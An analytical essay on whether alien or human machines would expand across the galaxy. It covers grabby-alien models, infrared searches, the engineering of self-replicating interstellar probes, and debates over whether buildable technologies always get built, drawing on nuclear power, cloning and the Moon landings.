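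We can see more than 10^20 stars that are billions of years old, and none has produced a visible interstellar civilisation. *Beware future filters* (Hanson, 2010) therefore puts the odds against any one star producing such a civilisation at 10^20 to 1 or more. If even a tenth of that difficulty (two of the twenty factors of ten) lies ahead of us, our own chance of starting a wave of colonisation is less than 1%. Sandberg and colleagues would put most of the difficulty in the past, so on their view the empty sky gives us little reason to expect such poor odds.

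### Why we would not expect to see them

The calculation above assumes that we would have been here to see the machines if they had come. But if machines had colonised the solar system a billion years ago, we would probably never have evolved. Latecomers like us can arise only where nobody has already settled, so we should expect to see an empty neighbourhood whether or not expansion is common.

Suppose there are many galaxies, half with no early civilisations and half with 100 each. If civilisations always expand, latecomers arise only in the first half. If each has a 1% chance of expanding, latecomers also arise in 36.6% of the second half, or about 68% of galaxies in total. Every latecomer sees an empty galaxy around her, so one who takes her own existence for granted learns nothing from seeing it, and her credence that civilisations always expand stays at 50%. The *self-indication assumption*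 instead favours hypotheses on which more people in her position exist. It favours the second hypothesis by about 68 to 50, which lowers her credence in the first back to 42%. Philosophers disagree about which approach is right. But if every galaxy certainly had 100 early civilisations, our existence would rule out on either approach that they all expanded, because there would then be no latecomers.

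*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) models this effect using "grabby" civilisations, which expand at a common speed, visibly change the regions they control, and last until another such civilisation displaces them. Hanson and colleagues estimate that these civilisations already control 40–50% of the universe, and that we could meet them in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years.

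Hanson and colleagues first argue that humans seem to have arrived early. If life must pass through *n* unlikely steps to reach our stage, the chance of finishing them within a time *T* is proportional to *T*ⁿ. They use *n* = 6 as their middle estimate, partly because of how quickly life began on Earth and how long the planet will remain habitable. A planet that stayed habitable ten times as long would then have a million times the chance of producing a civilisation. About 95% of stars will outlast the Sun, some by a factor of two thousand, so most civilisations should appear far in the future. Grabby civilisations would explain why we are here now, because they would soon fill the universe, and anyone who evolves naturally has to do so before they arrive.

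The other part explains why we can't see them. Ignoring the expansion of the universe, suppose a civilisation began spreading 100 million years ago at 90% of the speed of light. Its light has travelled 100 million light-years and its machines 90 million. We could see it and still be here only if it started between 90 and 100 million light-years away, in a shell that makes up about 27% of the volume its light has reached. At half the speed of light, the shell would make up about 88%, and we would be much more likely to see such a civilisation. Hanson and colleagues therefore infer that grabby civilisations expand at more than half the speed of light.

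The puzzle about timing is less certain than the arithmetic makes it look, because small, long-lived stars may be poor places for life. They produce violent flares, and their planets may always keep the same side facing them. If no planet stays habitable for more than ten billion years, we could be among the earliest 10% of civilisations, which isn't surprising enough to need a special explanation. Hanson and colleagues reply that we can rule out nearly all small stars only if we assume life has to develop much as it did on Earth. Their objection is reasonable, but we don't know how many other ways life could develop.

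Even if the model is right, most civilisations might stay home, because it describes only the ones that expand (the "grabby" ones) and leaves open how many quiet ones there are for each of them. At the middle estimate, there would have to be more than 10,000 quiet civilisations for every grabby one before we should expect even one other civilisation ever to have existed in our galaxy. For us to expect one now, there would have to be more than ten million, if quiet civilisations last a million years. So if our galaxy has had other civilisations, and we are typical, humanity's chance of expanding is probably well below 1%. Anyone who thinks our chance is much higher than that should expect us to be alone in the galaxy.

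### Searches for alien energy use

Machines that captured most of a star's light and released it as heat at about 300 kelvin would glow mainly in infrared, at a wavelength of around 10 micrometres. NASA's WISE space telescope mapped the whole sky at similar wavelengths. The G-HAT survey (Griffith and colleagues, 2015) searched the WISE data for galaxies that were unusually bright in infrared. Among 100,000 galaxies, it found none where a civilisation could be using more than 85% of the starlight, and only a few where one could be using more than 50%.

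The survey's result is good evidence against civilisations that use nearly all the light of their galaxies, at least in the galaxies surveyed. But the survey would miss a civilisation that had settled every star in a galaxy and used only 1% of the light. We also see distant galaxies as they were millions of years ago, so expansion could have begun there since.

In 2024 Matías Suazo and colleagues reported that Project Hephaistos had searched about five million stars in our own galaxy and found seven candidates for alien-built structures, all red dwarfs with unexplained infrared heat. Another team then found radio sources close to three of them, which suggests that dusty background galaxies may be producing the heat. Because dust can look like an alien structure, a candidate needs close study before it counts as evidence.

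Searches for radio signals and probes have covered even less of what might be there. According to Sandberg and colleagues, humanity's present ordinary radio emissions would be detectable only within about 59 light-years. Haqq-Misra and Baum point out that probes one to ten metres across could be in the asteroid belt or in stable orbits, unnoticed by us.

### Expansion that is hard to see

Ivliev argues in a preprint that machine expansion might be hard to detect. He thinks at least some civilisations with self-maintaining industry in space would send out small probes for safety, for research or to preserve knowledge. The probes would use little energy, replicate under strict controls and rarely communicate, so an infrared survey would miss them. The paper is a conceptual argument with rough estimates, and Ivliev states that he used AI tools to help draft it and survey the literature.

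He thinks the simplest explanation for the lack of any trace, even a small one, is that no old civilisation near enough to reach us ever built such an industry. Otherwise, in his view, every civilisation would have to either stay hidden or refuse to expand, so he doesn't conclude that quiet probes are probably all around us.

His objection to the idea that every civilisation refuses to expand also applies to the idea that all those that expand do so quietly. If some civilisations expand quietly, one might use resources more aggressively, spread faster and become visible. Hanson's models suggest that the aggressive ones would control the frontier. Ivliev replies that a careful AI would see uncontrolled replication as a serious risk, but every expanding civilisation would have to be that careful.

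Quiet expansion weakens the evidence from silence if we would miss every expanding civilisation for the same reason. If each civilisation in the earlier calculation had a separate 50% chance of being hidden, the result would barely change, because the chance of missing all 100 would be about one in 10^30. But suppose there is a 50% chance that our instruments cannot detect any expanding civilisation. Seeing nothing would then lower the probability that civilisations always expand from 50% to about 47%, rather than to 42% as before. A thorough search of the Moon, the asteroids and stable orbits that found no probes would make it less likely that we are missing every expanding civilisation, and would move the figure back towards 42%.

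## Whether machines could physically spread between the stars

If no machine could reach another star and copy itself there, expansion would be impossible whatever anyone wanted, and that alone would explain why we see no sign of alien machines. No known physical law rules out either step. The difficulties are engineering ones, and most of the evidence consists of designs on paper.

### A probe as a set of factories

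Barlow (2012), in *Galactic exploration by directed self-replicating probes*, thinks present technology points to a self-replicating probe much larger than the one people often picture, a single machine that moves around and copies itself like a bacterium. His probe carries robots, which explore the new star system and gather metals and ices, and a "slow assembler", which refines this material into components. The components go into one or more factories, which the probe has to build after it arrives. Only the finished factory can make more robots and assemblers. Barlow quotes Wiley, who warned that assumptions from biology distort how people think about such machines.

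A self-replicating machine is better pictured as a factory, because no single tool can make all its own parts. A robot arm contains motors, bearings, wiring and a computer, and making each of these requires different equipment, which has parts of its own. In 1980 Robert Freitas designed a probe whose payload was a 450-tonne robotic factory that would grow to full size after landing. *Self-replicating probes are imminent* (Ellery, 2022) lists the factory's components as excavators, chemical processors, a fabrication laboratory, assembly robots, a warehouse and "wardens" for repairs. Ellery thinks modern methods could merge or remove some of these. For example, a factory that makes each part only when it needs it can do without the warehouse.

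### Energy and launch

An object of mass *m* moving at speed *v* has a kinetic energy of ½*mv*², as long as *v* is well below the speed of light. At 10% of light speed, Freitas's factory would have about 2 × 10^20 joules of kinetic energy. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (Ellery, 2025) puts humanity's power use at about 20 trillion watts, so the launch would take at least as much energy as the world uses in four months. Launching the factory at 1% of light speed would take about 28 hours' worth.

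A rocket needs far more than this minimum because it also has to accelerate its own fuel. Barlow puts the mass of Freitas's probe, with fuel, at about 10 million tonnes, more than 20,000 times the mass of the factory. Its engine would fuse deuterium and helium-3, which other machines would first have to collect from Jupiter's atmosphere. Ellery rejects this kind of engine for a replicating probe because every copy would have to mine a gas giant and make engine parts from superconductors and rare metals such as hafnium.

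He prefers a thin sail pushed by a laser, because the probe then carries neither the laser nor any propellant. In a 1984 design by the physicist Robert Forward, a 65-gigawatt laser pushes a sail 3.8 kilometres wide to 11% of the speed of light. The laser would use about as much power as 65 large nuclear reactors produce. The lens that focuses it would be 1,000 kilometres across, and nobody has built a lens close to that size.

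### Cruise and braking

If a probe travelled at a tenth of light speed, a dust grain five micrometres across would hit it with about 450 joules, roughly the energy of a pistol bullet. Probes at that speed would therefore need shielding that can wear away slowly. At 1% of light speed, the same grain would deliver only 4.5 joules, but the trip to the nearest star would take more than 400 years.

The probe also needs power on the way. *Near-Term Self-replicating Probes* (Borgue and Hein, 2020) points out that sunlight falls from 1,374 watts per square metre near the Earth to about 50 near Jupiter, and that solar panels are nearly useless beyond the solar system. The Voyager spacecraft run on the heat of decaying plutonium-238, but half of it decays every 88 years, so only about 3% would remain after 430 years. A fission reactor would last longer, but asteroids contain less than one part per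 million of the necessary fuel, and most reactor designs require enriched uranium. Ellery's 2025 paper suggests copying the Magnox reactor, an early British type that burns natural uranium, and argues that machines could build one from lunar materials.

Braking is harder than launching because there is no laser at the destination. To stop Forward's probe, the laser at home would have to shine on a ring-shaped sail 100 kilometres across, which would reflect the light back onto the payload to slow it down. According to Ellery, this would take 26 terawatts, which is 400 times the power of the launch and more than humanity now uses. A magnetic sail, which slows a probe by pushing against magnetic fields in space, would need neither a distant laser nor fuel. A probe travelling at Barlow's 1% of light speed would have much less energy to lose, so it would be far easier to brake as well as to launch.

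### Mining, manufacture and copying

Once the probe has stopped, it needs raw materials. Ellery expects asteroids elsewhere to resemble ours because the same chemistry formed them. In a 2025 paper, he estimates that stars with at least a tenth of the Sun's proportion of heavy elements will have usable planets and asteroids, which covers most of the galaxy's disc. He tries to design everything around a short list of materials, including iron, aluminium, nickel, glass and silicone, because each extra material requires more mines and chemical plants, which the probe must also copy.

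Microchips are the most difficult parts to make on site. Ellery proposes vacuum tubes instead, since they need only a few materials and tolerate much rougher manufacturing. But the tubes are bulky. The Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, has 80 billion transistors, and the same number of tubes at one cubic centimetre each would fill 80,000 cubic metres, or about 32 Olympic swimming pools. Ellery hopes to save space by wiring the tubes into analogue neural networks, which could need far fewer of them. Whether such a computer could run a mine and a factory is unknown.

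Borgue and Hein take the opposite approach and have the probe carry its chips from home. They estimate that a probe of under 100 kilograms, using current and near-term technology, could make 70% of its own mass. They think this would be worthwhile for missions that need more than about a dozen probes. But if the first probe carried enough chips for 100 copies, copying would stop after the hundredth, however much metal was available, so this approach would not fill a galaxy.

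The machines also have to work in places their makers have never seen. *Artificial Intelligence for Interstellar Travel* (2018) identifies the main challenge for a replicating probe's AI as adapting the probe's design to the resources in each star system. If nickel is scarce, for instance, the probe may have to redesign its wiring. This conflicts with the usual way of preventing dangerous mutations, which is to keep the design fixed. Ellery suggests storing the probe's program in a form it can't alter, so that learning can't override its instructions. But a probe with a fixed design may fail at the first unusual star, and letting it change its design freely makes it harder to trust.

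Accidental changes are a separate problem. In 2015 Axel Kowald argued that copying errors would build up over generations until the probes stopped working. Ellery replies, much as Shulman did, that error correction can make copying as accurate as the designers like. This can protect the instructions, but it doesn't ensure that the factory follows them accurately. If a measuring tool is slightly wrong, the parts it checks will be wrong too, perhaps including the next measuring tool. The 2025 paper relies on precise measurement and calibration to prevent this. Probes could calibrate their tools against the wavelengths of light that atoms emit, which are the same everywhere.

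Ellery calculates that if each probe made two more, 24 generations would produce 424 billion probes, enough for every star in the galaxy. But he also assumes early journeys of 100 years at a tenth of light speed, or ten light-years each. Twenty-four of these would cover only 240 light-years, and the galaxy is 100,000 light-years across. Crossing it in Barlow's hops of 100 light-years would take about 1,000 generations, so errors would accumulate over many more generations than the 24 in Ellery's calculation.

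Expansion could continue even if most probes failed, because each colony needs only one successor on average, as in Hanson's model. If a factory launched 1,000 probes and 99% failed, it would still have ten successors.

### Relaunch and the speed of the spread

Before it can send anything on, a new factory has to make the launch system as well as the probes. With laser sails, that means another giant laser and lens. Barlow allows 1,000 years between a probe's arrival and the next launch, after which an early colony might send out between 1,000 and 10,000 probes. If *h* is the length of each hop, *T* the time spent at each stop and *v* the speed of the probes, the frontier advances at

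*h* / (*T* + *h*/*v*)

Probes travelling at 1% of light speed take 10,000 years to cover 100 light-years. If they stop for 1,000 years after each such hop to build factories, the frontier moves at ten elevenths of the probes' speed and crosses the galaxy in about 11 million years. Probes ten times as fast would cross it in 2 million years with the same hops. If they stopped every ten light-years instead, they would take 11 million years again, because they would spend most of their time building factories.

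Copying supplies enough probes, so the time needed to fill the galaxy depends on how long travel and building take. Wiley collects published estimates that run from 4 million to 300 million years. Hart's estimate was lower, at 650,000 years with an upper limit of 2 million, according to Centauri Dreams' *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem* (2026). Ellery's 2025 paper reports that the choice of propulsion changes the time by a factor of only about 100. All these estimates are small compared with the age of the galaxy, so even a large error in the speed wouldn't prevent the spread.

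Wiley adds that settlement need not lag behind exploration. If a civilisation's members are computer programs, they can travel on the probes and settle each system while the factory is being built.

### Armstrong and Sandberg's plan for other galaxies

In the most ambitious design, humanity would send probes to every galaxy still within reach. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) examine whether this is possible in *Eternity in six hours*. They assume that people will eventually be able to do anything that nature does and to automate any task. Since living things copy themselves and brains think, self-replicating machines and AI follow from these assumptions. Armstrong and Sandberg expect both to become available within a few thousand years.

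Armstrong and Sandberg choose a replicator weighing 30 grams. They point out that an acorn can weigh as little as a gram, yet it builds a large structure that produces more acorns. This shows that a small object can start a large construction project, but a probe would start on bare rock, without the soil, water and air that an acorn has. They accept that their replicator's task would be harder, and keep 500 tonnes, based on Freitas's design, as an upper limit on its mass.

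Machines would power the launches by taking Mercury apart and turning half of it into solar collectors orbiting the Sun. The work starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury's surface. A third of the sunlight becomes useful power, and a tenth of that power is used to launch material into space, which takes about nine million joules per kilogram. At that rate, the first square kilometre can lift enough material in five years for about 670 more square kilometres of collectors. Each new collector then helps to lift the next batch, and about six rounds are enough to surround the Sun. Allowing five years to process each batch, Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that the job would take 31 years, with most of the planet disappearing in the last four.

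Fixed launchers, such as long magnetic guns, would then fire the probes directly at their target galaxies, so the probes would carry fuel only for braking. Armstrong and Sandberg assume two probes per galaxy at the lower speeds and 40 at 99% of light speed, where dust is more dangerous. The last column of the table shows how long the collectors would have to run to power all the launches.

| Braking method | Launch mass | Speed (% of light speed) | Galaxies in reach | Collector time |
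|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission rocket | 35 tonnes | 50% | 116 million | 30 minutes |
| Fusion rocket | 15 tonnes | 80% | 762 million | 6 hours |
| Antimatter rocket | 5 kg | 99% | 4.1 billion | 2 hours 19 minutes |
| None | 1 kg | 99% | 4.1 billion | 24 minutes |

Faster probes reach more galaxies because the expansion of the universe carries the distant ones away. The expansion also makes the case in the last row possible, since a probe aimed at a very distant galaxy could be moving slowly relative to that galaxy when it arrives. After arriving, each replicator would build its own collectors to power a second wave of launches, as in Sandberg's later analysis.

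The six-hour figure depends on the replicator weighing 30 grams. Launching 500-tonne replicators would take between 754 and 11,400 years of the Sun's output, which is far more energy but still a short time on a cosmic scale.

Dust is a more serious problem. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that each probe can shrink its cross-section to one square centimetre while it coasts. The number of probes needed for one to survive rises exponentially with that area. On the longest journeys at 99% of light speed, the number is about 31 at one square centimetre, about 940 at two, and more than 700 trillion at ten. The heavier probes could hardly be as thin as assumed, since 35 tonnes of solid uranium with a cross-section of one square centimetre would make a rod 18 kilometres long.

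The fuel for braking would not last either. Their fusion rocket burns tritium, half of which decays in about 12 years. Uranium-235 has a half-life of 704 million years, so a fission rocket would have less than a fifth of its fuel left after two billion years.

These problems count against the particular designs more than against travel between galaxies. Armstrong and Sandberg deliberately leave out magnetic sails and most kinds of shielding, which might solve both problems. Slower expansion would also cover enormous distances. David Kipping's *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (2026) models spheres of probes that grow at a constant speed while the expansion of the universe limits how far they spread. According to an article on Centauri Dreams, he finds that probes moving at a tenth of light speed could have filled half the universe by now if just one galaxy in 240,000 had launched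 them. But his model assumes working probes, and one reader of the article objects that nobody knows whether anyone can build them.

### What exists in late 2026

Ellery calls self-replicating probes "imminent". By 2022 his group had 3D-printed a prototype electric motor, although it used wound coils and needed some assembly by hand. The group had also deposited molten aluminium on silicone, a step towards printing metal and plastic together, and used a printed motor to assemble simple panels. It had not yet printed the vacuum tubes for its computers. The newsletter article *Cosmic Clue* adds that the group has extracted aluminium from imitation lunar soil and printed it into working hardware.

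These are real steps, and motors are a sensible place to start because nearly every robot needs them. But no group has publicly demonstrated a machine that can make a working copy of itself from rock. When Borgue and Hein reviewed the field in 2020, existing self-replicating machines only assembled ready-made parts, which is much easier than making the parts. Even a self-copying factory on the Moon would be a long way from one that can travel to another star. "Imminent" therefore looks much too strong for an interstellar probe.

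Autonomy has advanced faster than manufacturing. METR, a research organisation, measures the length of task an AI system can complete half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview a horizon of "at least 16 hours" and warned that its current tasks can't reliably measure anything longer. A 16-hour horizon would have to double about 13 times to reach fifty working years.

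A higher score wouldn't by itself show that a system could run a probe. A program can rerun failed code in seconds, but a probe might have to mine and refine more metal to replace a broken drill. It would also have to work for decades or centuries without anyone repairing its hardware. In a 2025 paper, Ellery doubts that language models are suited to this, because they don't learn by moving and acting in the physical world. He favours systems that combine neural networks with explicit rules. Barlow is more optimistic about the job's demands. He thinks the probe's decisions, such as whether it can move an asteroid's material to the factory, would need great skill within a narrow range but not human-level judgement overall. A probe would also have centuries to try again after a mistake, unless the mistake destroyed it.

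Companies have started putting AI hardware into orbit. In May 2025 the Chinese company ADA Space launched 12 satellites for a planned computing network of 2,800, and in November 2025 the American start-up Starcloud launched a satellite carrying an Nvidia H100 chip. Google said in November 2025 that it planned to launch two prototypes by early 2027, and in January 2026 SpaceX asked American regulators for permission to operate up to a million satellites as data centres. The satellites already launched show that powerful chips can run in space, but not that machines can make chips there.

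Present machines fall far short of a working probe, but there is no known reason why this must be permanent. This removes one objection to expansion, that the distances make it impossible, but it doesn't show that anything would cause expansion. Armstrong and Sandberg don't claim otherwise. They assume that humanity has a "collective burning desire" to colonise the universe so that they can study the practical problems. If their figures are roughly right, the desire wouldn't have to be collective, although someone would still have to want to expand. A group with one ten-thousandth of the Sun's output could collect enough energy for even the six-hour launch in about seven years, which would make it easier for a small minority to start an expansion.

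## Whether technologies that can be built always get built

An interstellar probe may be possible, but that doesn't mean anyone will build one. Bostrom's *technological completion conjecture* is the most careful statement of the idea that possible technologies eventually appear. On this view, if research and development never effectively stop, people will eventually gain every important basic capability that technology could give them.

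The conjecture is about capabilities, not particular machines. For example, either a laser sail or a fusion rocket could provide the ability to reach another star. Bostrom gives two reasons why research priorities might not matter in the long run. People may reach a neglected capability by an indirect route, or general progress may make it so easy that a tiny effort is enough. He compares research to pouring sand into a large box. If you keep pouring, the box fills wherever you pour, though your choice affects where the sand piles up first.

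He also describes two ways the conjecture could be false. A capability could be consistent with physics but too difficult to develop, however long people tried. Or people could be able to develop it but never do so, even while other research continued. The second possibility matters more here, because the conjecture holds only if nobody blocks the development of particular capabilities.

If the conjecture is true, a civilisation that survives and keeps doing research will eventually be able to send out self-replicating probes, even if it never does.

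### The historical case for inevitability

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, go further than Bostrom. They argue that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever people choose, and that bans only delay them. They conclude that people may as well hasten the outcome, and end the essay by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs. The three founded Mechanize, a start-up whose business is automating work. Their commercial interest is a reason to check their historical claims carefully, but it doesn't make those claims wrong.

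People who think that technologies that can be built always get built point first to simultaneous invention. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the process that smelters still use to make aluminium. Hans von Ohain in Germany and Frank Whittle in Britain first ran their jet engines about a month apart in 1937. On 14 February 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones. The sociologist Robert Merton thought such multiple discoveries were normal in science, and that discoveries made only once were the ones that needed explaining.

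These cases are good evidence that no single inventor was essential. We would still have telephones without Bell, for example. But a list of inventions leaves out the ones nobody made. Suppose each possible invention has, on average, two independent inventors per century, arriving at random. After one century, about 59% of possible inventions would have two or more inventors, so multiple discovery would be the normal pattern, as Merton said, but 14% would have none. After five centuries at the same rate, fewer than one in 20,000 would remain unmade, and Bostrom's box would be almost full. The calculation doesn't apply to an invention that people deliberately avoid, because its rate could be close to zero.

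Barnett and colleagues also compare societies that developed separately. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, its people had been out of contact with Europe for more than 10,000 years. Yet Spain and the Aztec empire both had irrigated farmland, cities with rectangular street grids, currency, the concept of zero, a monarch, a hereditary nobility and officials who collected taxes. Barnett and colleagues infer that a problem often has only one efficient solution, which societies find independently.

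Farming and government arose independently in the Americas and the Old World, which is fairly strong evidence that neither depended much on chance. This natural experiment, one of the best in history, is weaker evidence that expansion is inevitable, because the Spanish built ocean-going ships and crossed the Atlantic, and the Aztecs did not. An advocate of inevitability can reply that only one side needed to build ships for the two to meet.

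Their case ends with a list of failed bans. Catholic monarchies tried to control the printing press through licensing and censorship, but Protestantism grew anyway. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, and smugglers took the designs abroad. In the 1990s the American government tried to restrict strong encryption, but its efforts collapsed within five years as the software spread online. In all three cases, however, one government or a few tried to contain a technology that already existed, which is harder than not inventing it in the first place.

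### Unused wheels and single decisions

Drago's *Technocalvinism* replies to the essay point by point. He too has a commercial interest, because he co-founded Workshop Labs, which is developing AI to help individuals keep their place in the economy.

Drago's best example is the wheel. People in Mesoamerica knew about wheels and put them on toys, but didn't use them for transport. The Maya built raised roads, one more than sixty miles long, but had no carts. Some historians blame a lack of suitable animals. Drago answers that people could have pushed wheelbarrows or handcarts, and that the Incas had llamas but only loaded them with packs. He adds that the ancient Greeks built a geared device for astronomical calculation in the second century BC, and that nobody made anything as complex again until at least the fourteenth century AD.

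These examples refute the claim that people always make useful inventions soon after they become possible, but not the completion conjecture, since wheels are now common in Mexico. Drago objects that those wheels came from abroad, and that spreading an invention is different from inventing it. That distinction matters if the question is whether every society invents the same things, but much less for expansion, where one inventor may be enough.

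Another objection is that a single decision can have vast effects. On 26 September 1983, Soviet early-warning systems reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged it a false alarm. If he had reported an attack, his superiors might have started a nuclear war, which could have ended technological development for centuries or for good. The example shows how the condition of Bostrom's conjecture might fail, but it doesn't show people leaving a technology unbuilt while research continues.

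Drago also argues that people can change the order in which technologies arrive. Solar and wind power used to cost much more than coal, and market incentives alone would have left them undeveloped for longer. Governments subsidised them, manufacturers learned to make them cheaply, and they now compete with fossil fuels on cost. This is a good example of deliberate steering, but the governments steered by adding an alternative, and the world still burns a great deal of coal.

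### A version that could be tested

Drago's most serious charge is that the Mechanize thesis is unfalsifiable. The Mechanize essay begins with technology in general but later narrows the claim to technologies that offer "quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages". Drago complains that if people leave a technology unbuilt, defenders of the thesis can always say that its advantage wasn't decisive or that people will build it later.

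He is right about the broad version. The completion conjecture has the same problem because it has no deadline, so no finite wait could refute it. But a claim without a deadline can still be tested if it comes with a rate. For example, physicists can measure the half-life of plutonium-238 without waiting for every atom to decay.

The narrower version can be tested too, if the advantage is judged in advance. For example:

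*Suppose well-informed people expect a technology to give its owner a large economic or military advantage within twenty years. They know of no substitute that would provide most of the benefit, and at least two rival powers can afford it. Then at least one power will deploy it within fifty years of its becoming feasible.*

The numbers are arbitrary, but anyone testing the claim would have to set them before choosing the cases and use estimates made at the time, since it is too easy to decide afterwards that an abandoned technology was never worth much. Several technologies that met the conditions and stayed unused for fifty years would count heavily against the claim.

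### Nuclear power, human cloning and nuclear weapons

Many countries have restricted nuclear power despite its benefits. In *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, the research group AI Impacts estimates that these restrictions sometimes cost a country tens of billions of dollars and cause thousands of deaths every year. It also estimates that safety regulation has made American plants ten times as expensive to build. Barnett and colleagues reply that nuclear power is easy to restrict because coal, gas and hydroelectric power supply electricity at a similar price. That seems right, and the world hasn't given up nuclear power anyway. Italy banned it, but France gets most of its electricity from it.

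Nuclear power raises a problem for Bostrom's picture of the box. According to AI Impacts, plants at first became cheaper at a steady rate as total capacity grew. From about 1970, opposition and regulation reduced construction, so engineers had fewer chances to learn how to build plants cheaply and safely. High costs then discouraged further building. A neglected technology doesn't necessarily become easier to build with time, although progress in other fields may still help it.

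Human cloning looks like a better case of restraint, because there is no confirmed example of anyone doing it, but it is weak evidence for either side. Barnett and colleagues accept that it appears to be a counterexample, but they point out that it has been feasible for only about one generation, and they think it would take decades or centuries to give anyone a real competitive advantage. A cloned engineer would take more than twenty years to grow up and train, and a rival could train ordinary children in the meantime.

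Barnett and colleagues consider the true test to be nuclear weapons, which are far more powerful than any alternative. Nine countries have them despite decades of effort to stop their spread. But the legal scholar Matthijs Maas estimates in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) that states undertook or considered about 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes, and notes that they abandoned most of them. South Africa built six bombs, then dismantled them.

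Not every state able to gain a decisive weapon will do so. But at least one state built the nuclear bomb, and restraint by more than twenty others didn't make it disappear. Expansion into space is similar, since one successful launch could outweigh any number of decisions not to launch.

### Does restraint need a substitute or a slow payoff?

Barnett and colleagues explain the exceptions by arguing that people can restrain a technology if something else does the job about as well, or if its advantages arrive slowly. The table applies this rule to the three cases above, two others that AI Impacts studied, and interstellar probes. The judgements in the middle columns are rough.

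| Technology | Quick, large gain? | Close substitute? | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Moderate | Yes | Some countries restrict it |
| Human cloning | No | Yes | No confirmed case |
| Nuclear weapons | Yes | An ally's weapons, for some | Nine countries have them |
| Geoengineering | Large, mostly later this century | Cutting emissions, at greater cost | Opponents have blocked experiments |
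| Covid challenge trials | Yes, for society | Ordinary trials, which were slower | First trial came after vaccine approval |
| Interstellar probes | No | Resources closer to home | No launch |

Geoengineering and challenge trials fit the rule worst. Geoengineering here means cooling the Earth, for instance by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere. AI Impacts estimates that it could bring benefits of $1–10 trillion a year for $1–10 billion. In a challenge trial, researchers deliberately infect vaccinated volunteers instead of waiting for them to catch the disease. Such trials might have brought covid vaccines forward by more than a month and saved many thousands of lives.

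AI Impacts suspects that the explanation may be who stood to gain. Drug companies would not have received most of the value of the lives saved, so they had less reason to challenge medical ethics boards. This explanation works less well for geoengineering, because even with the lowest benefit and the highest cost, a country that received just 1% of the benefit could pay for the whole scheme and break even. It isn't surprising that nobody has deployed it yet, since most of the benefit lies in the future, but it is more surprising that opponents have stopped small experiments.

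Maas also mentions Japan's Tokugawa rulers, who restricted firearms for about 250 years even though guns gave a quick advantage and swords were a poor substitute. Historians disagree about how strict the policy was. The rulers could safely restrict guns because they had no serious rival at home and little contact with enemies abroad. Restraint may therefore also work when there is no competition.

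The rule is roughly right for technologies that bring benefits quickly, but probes to other stars would not. The journeys would take decades at best, and the Sun's planets and asteroids could supply the probes' makers for a very long time. Interstellar expansion is therefore, by Mechanize's rule, something people might manage not to do, like human cloning. But one generation without cloning is poor evidence about the next million years, and a few decades might not seem slow to machines that last for millennia.

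### Lists of technologies left unbuilt

Maas has compiled a preliminary list of about 160 possible cases of technological restraint, many of which still need investigation. In his essay he separates technologies that arrived late from those that people abandoned. People had been weaving for about five thousand years before the flying shuttle, a simple device for carrying thread across a loom, appeared in 1733. English inventors neglected mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. The abandoned projects include a Soviet computer network, nuclear-powered aircraft, radiological "death dust" and Edward Teller's idea for a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima.

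Maas thinks we underestimate how common technological restraint is. People remember the weapons that states built, while rejected plans get little mention or leave no public record. People may also assume that a technology was abandoned because it could never have worked, when the real reason was a treaty, a moral objection or a quarrel between departments.

A list of abandoned technologies can also mislead in the opposite direction, because it will include some that people dropped simply because they weren't much use. Maas attributes the decline of early electric cars partly to the belief that petrol cars were more masculine, but their batteries' limited range is at least as plausible an explanation. Ballistic missiles made nuclear-powered bombers unnecessary. Electric cars eventually came back, and the flying shuttle and the sawmill did eventually arrive, so much of the evidence is about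 delay, sometimes for a very long time.

AI Impacts uses a stricter definition. In its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, a case counts only if someone could have expected to gain substantially from a technology but held back because of harm that would not directly affect them. This excludes projects that were merely too expensive or too dangerous for their owners. *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three investigated cases: nuclear power, geoengineering and vaccine challenge trials. Another eleven are plausible but uninvestigated, so it is too early to estimate how often restraint succeeds.

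The three studies still show how people can hold back a technology. Regulators get the blame for approving something harmful but little credit for approving something useful, so they have good reason to refuse. A small scientific community can also discourage a line of research by making it taboo, though such a taboo may be fragile. In 2006 the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo on geoengineering research, and within two years the number of papers had risen more than twentyfold. But opponents have continued to block experiments, so a technology can remain unused after the taboo on studying it has gone.

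### The Moon and O'Neill's colonies

Space travel has its own history of unused capabilities. Twelve Americans walked on the Moon between 1969 and 1972, and nobody has since. The United States cancelled the last three planned landings and put some of the Moon rockets it had already built in museums. NASA's share of federal spending fell from over 4% in 1966 to about 1% in 1975.

Drago cites the Moon landings as proof that a determined government can develop a technology long before the market would. The end of the landings shows that a government can also abandon such a technology when it loses interest. By 1972 the United States had beaten the Soviet Union to the Moon, and going again offered little economic or military advantage. According to Drago, Mechanize dismisses the Apollo programme as useless. If so, Mechanize should expect people to neglect interstellar probes for the same reason,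 at least until they have something to gain from them.

No one has built even a small version of the huge rotating habitats that Gerard O'Neill, a physicist at Princeton, proposed in 1974. Workers would build them in orbit, mainly from lunar material, and he thought the first could house 10,000 people as early as 1988. He later suggested that the colonists could pay their way by building satellites to beam solar power to Earth. The plan depended on cheap launches, but the Space Shuttle cost far more per flight than NASA had promised, and power stations on the ground were a much cheaper source of electricity.

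Neither case shows that people have given up on space colonies or Moon landings for good. NASA's Artemis programme aims to put astronauts back on the Moon, and reusable rockets have made launches much cheaper. A fifty-year gap is also tiny compared with the time it would take to fill a galaxy. But enthusiasm and a detailed design weren't enough to get O'Neill's colonies built, and the Moon landings ended despite their success because nobody kept paying for them.

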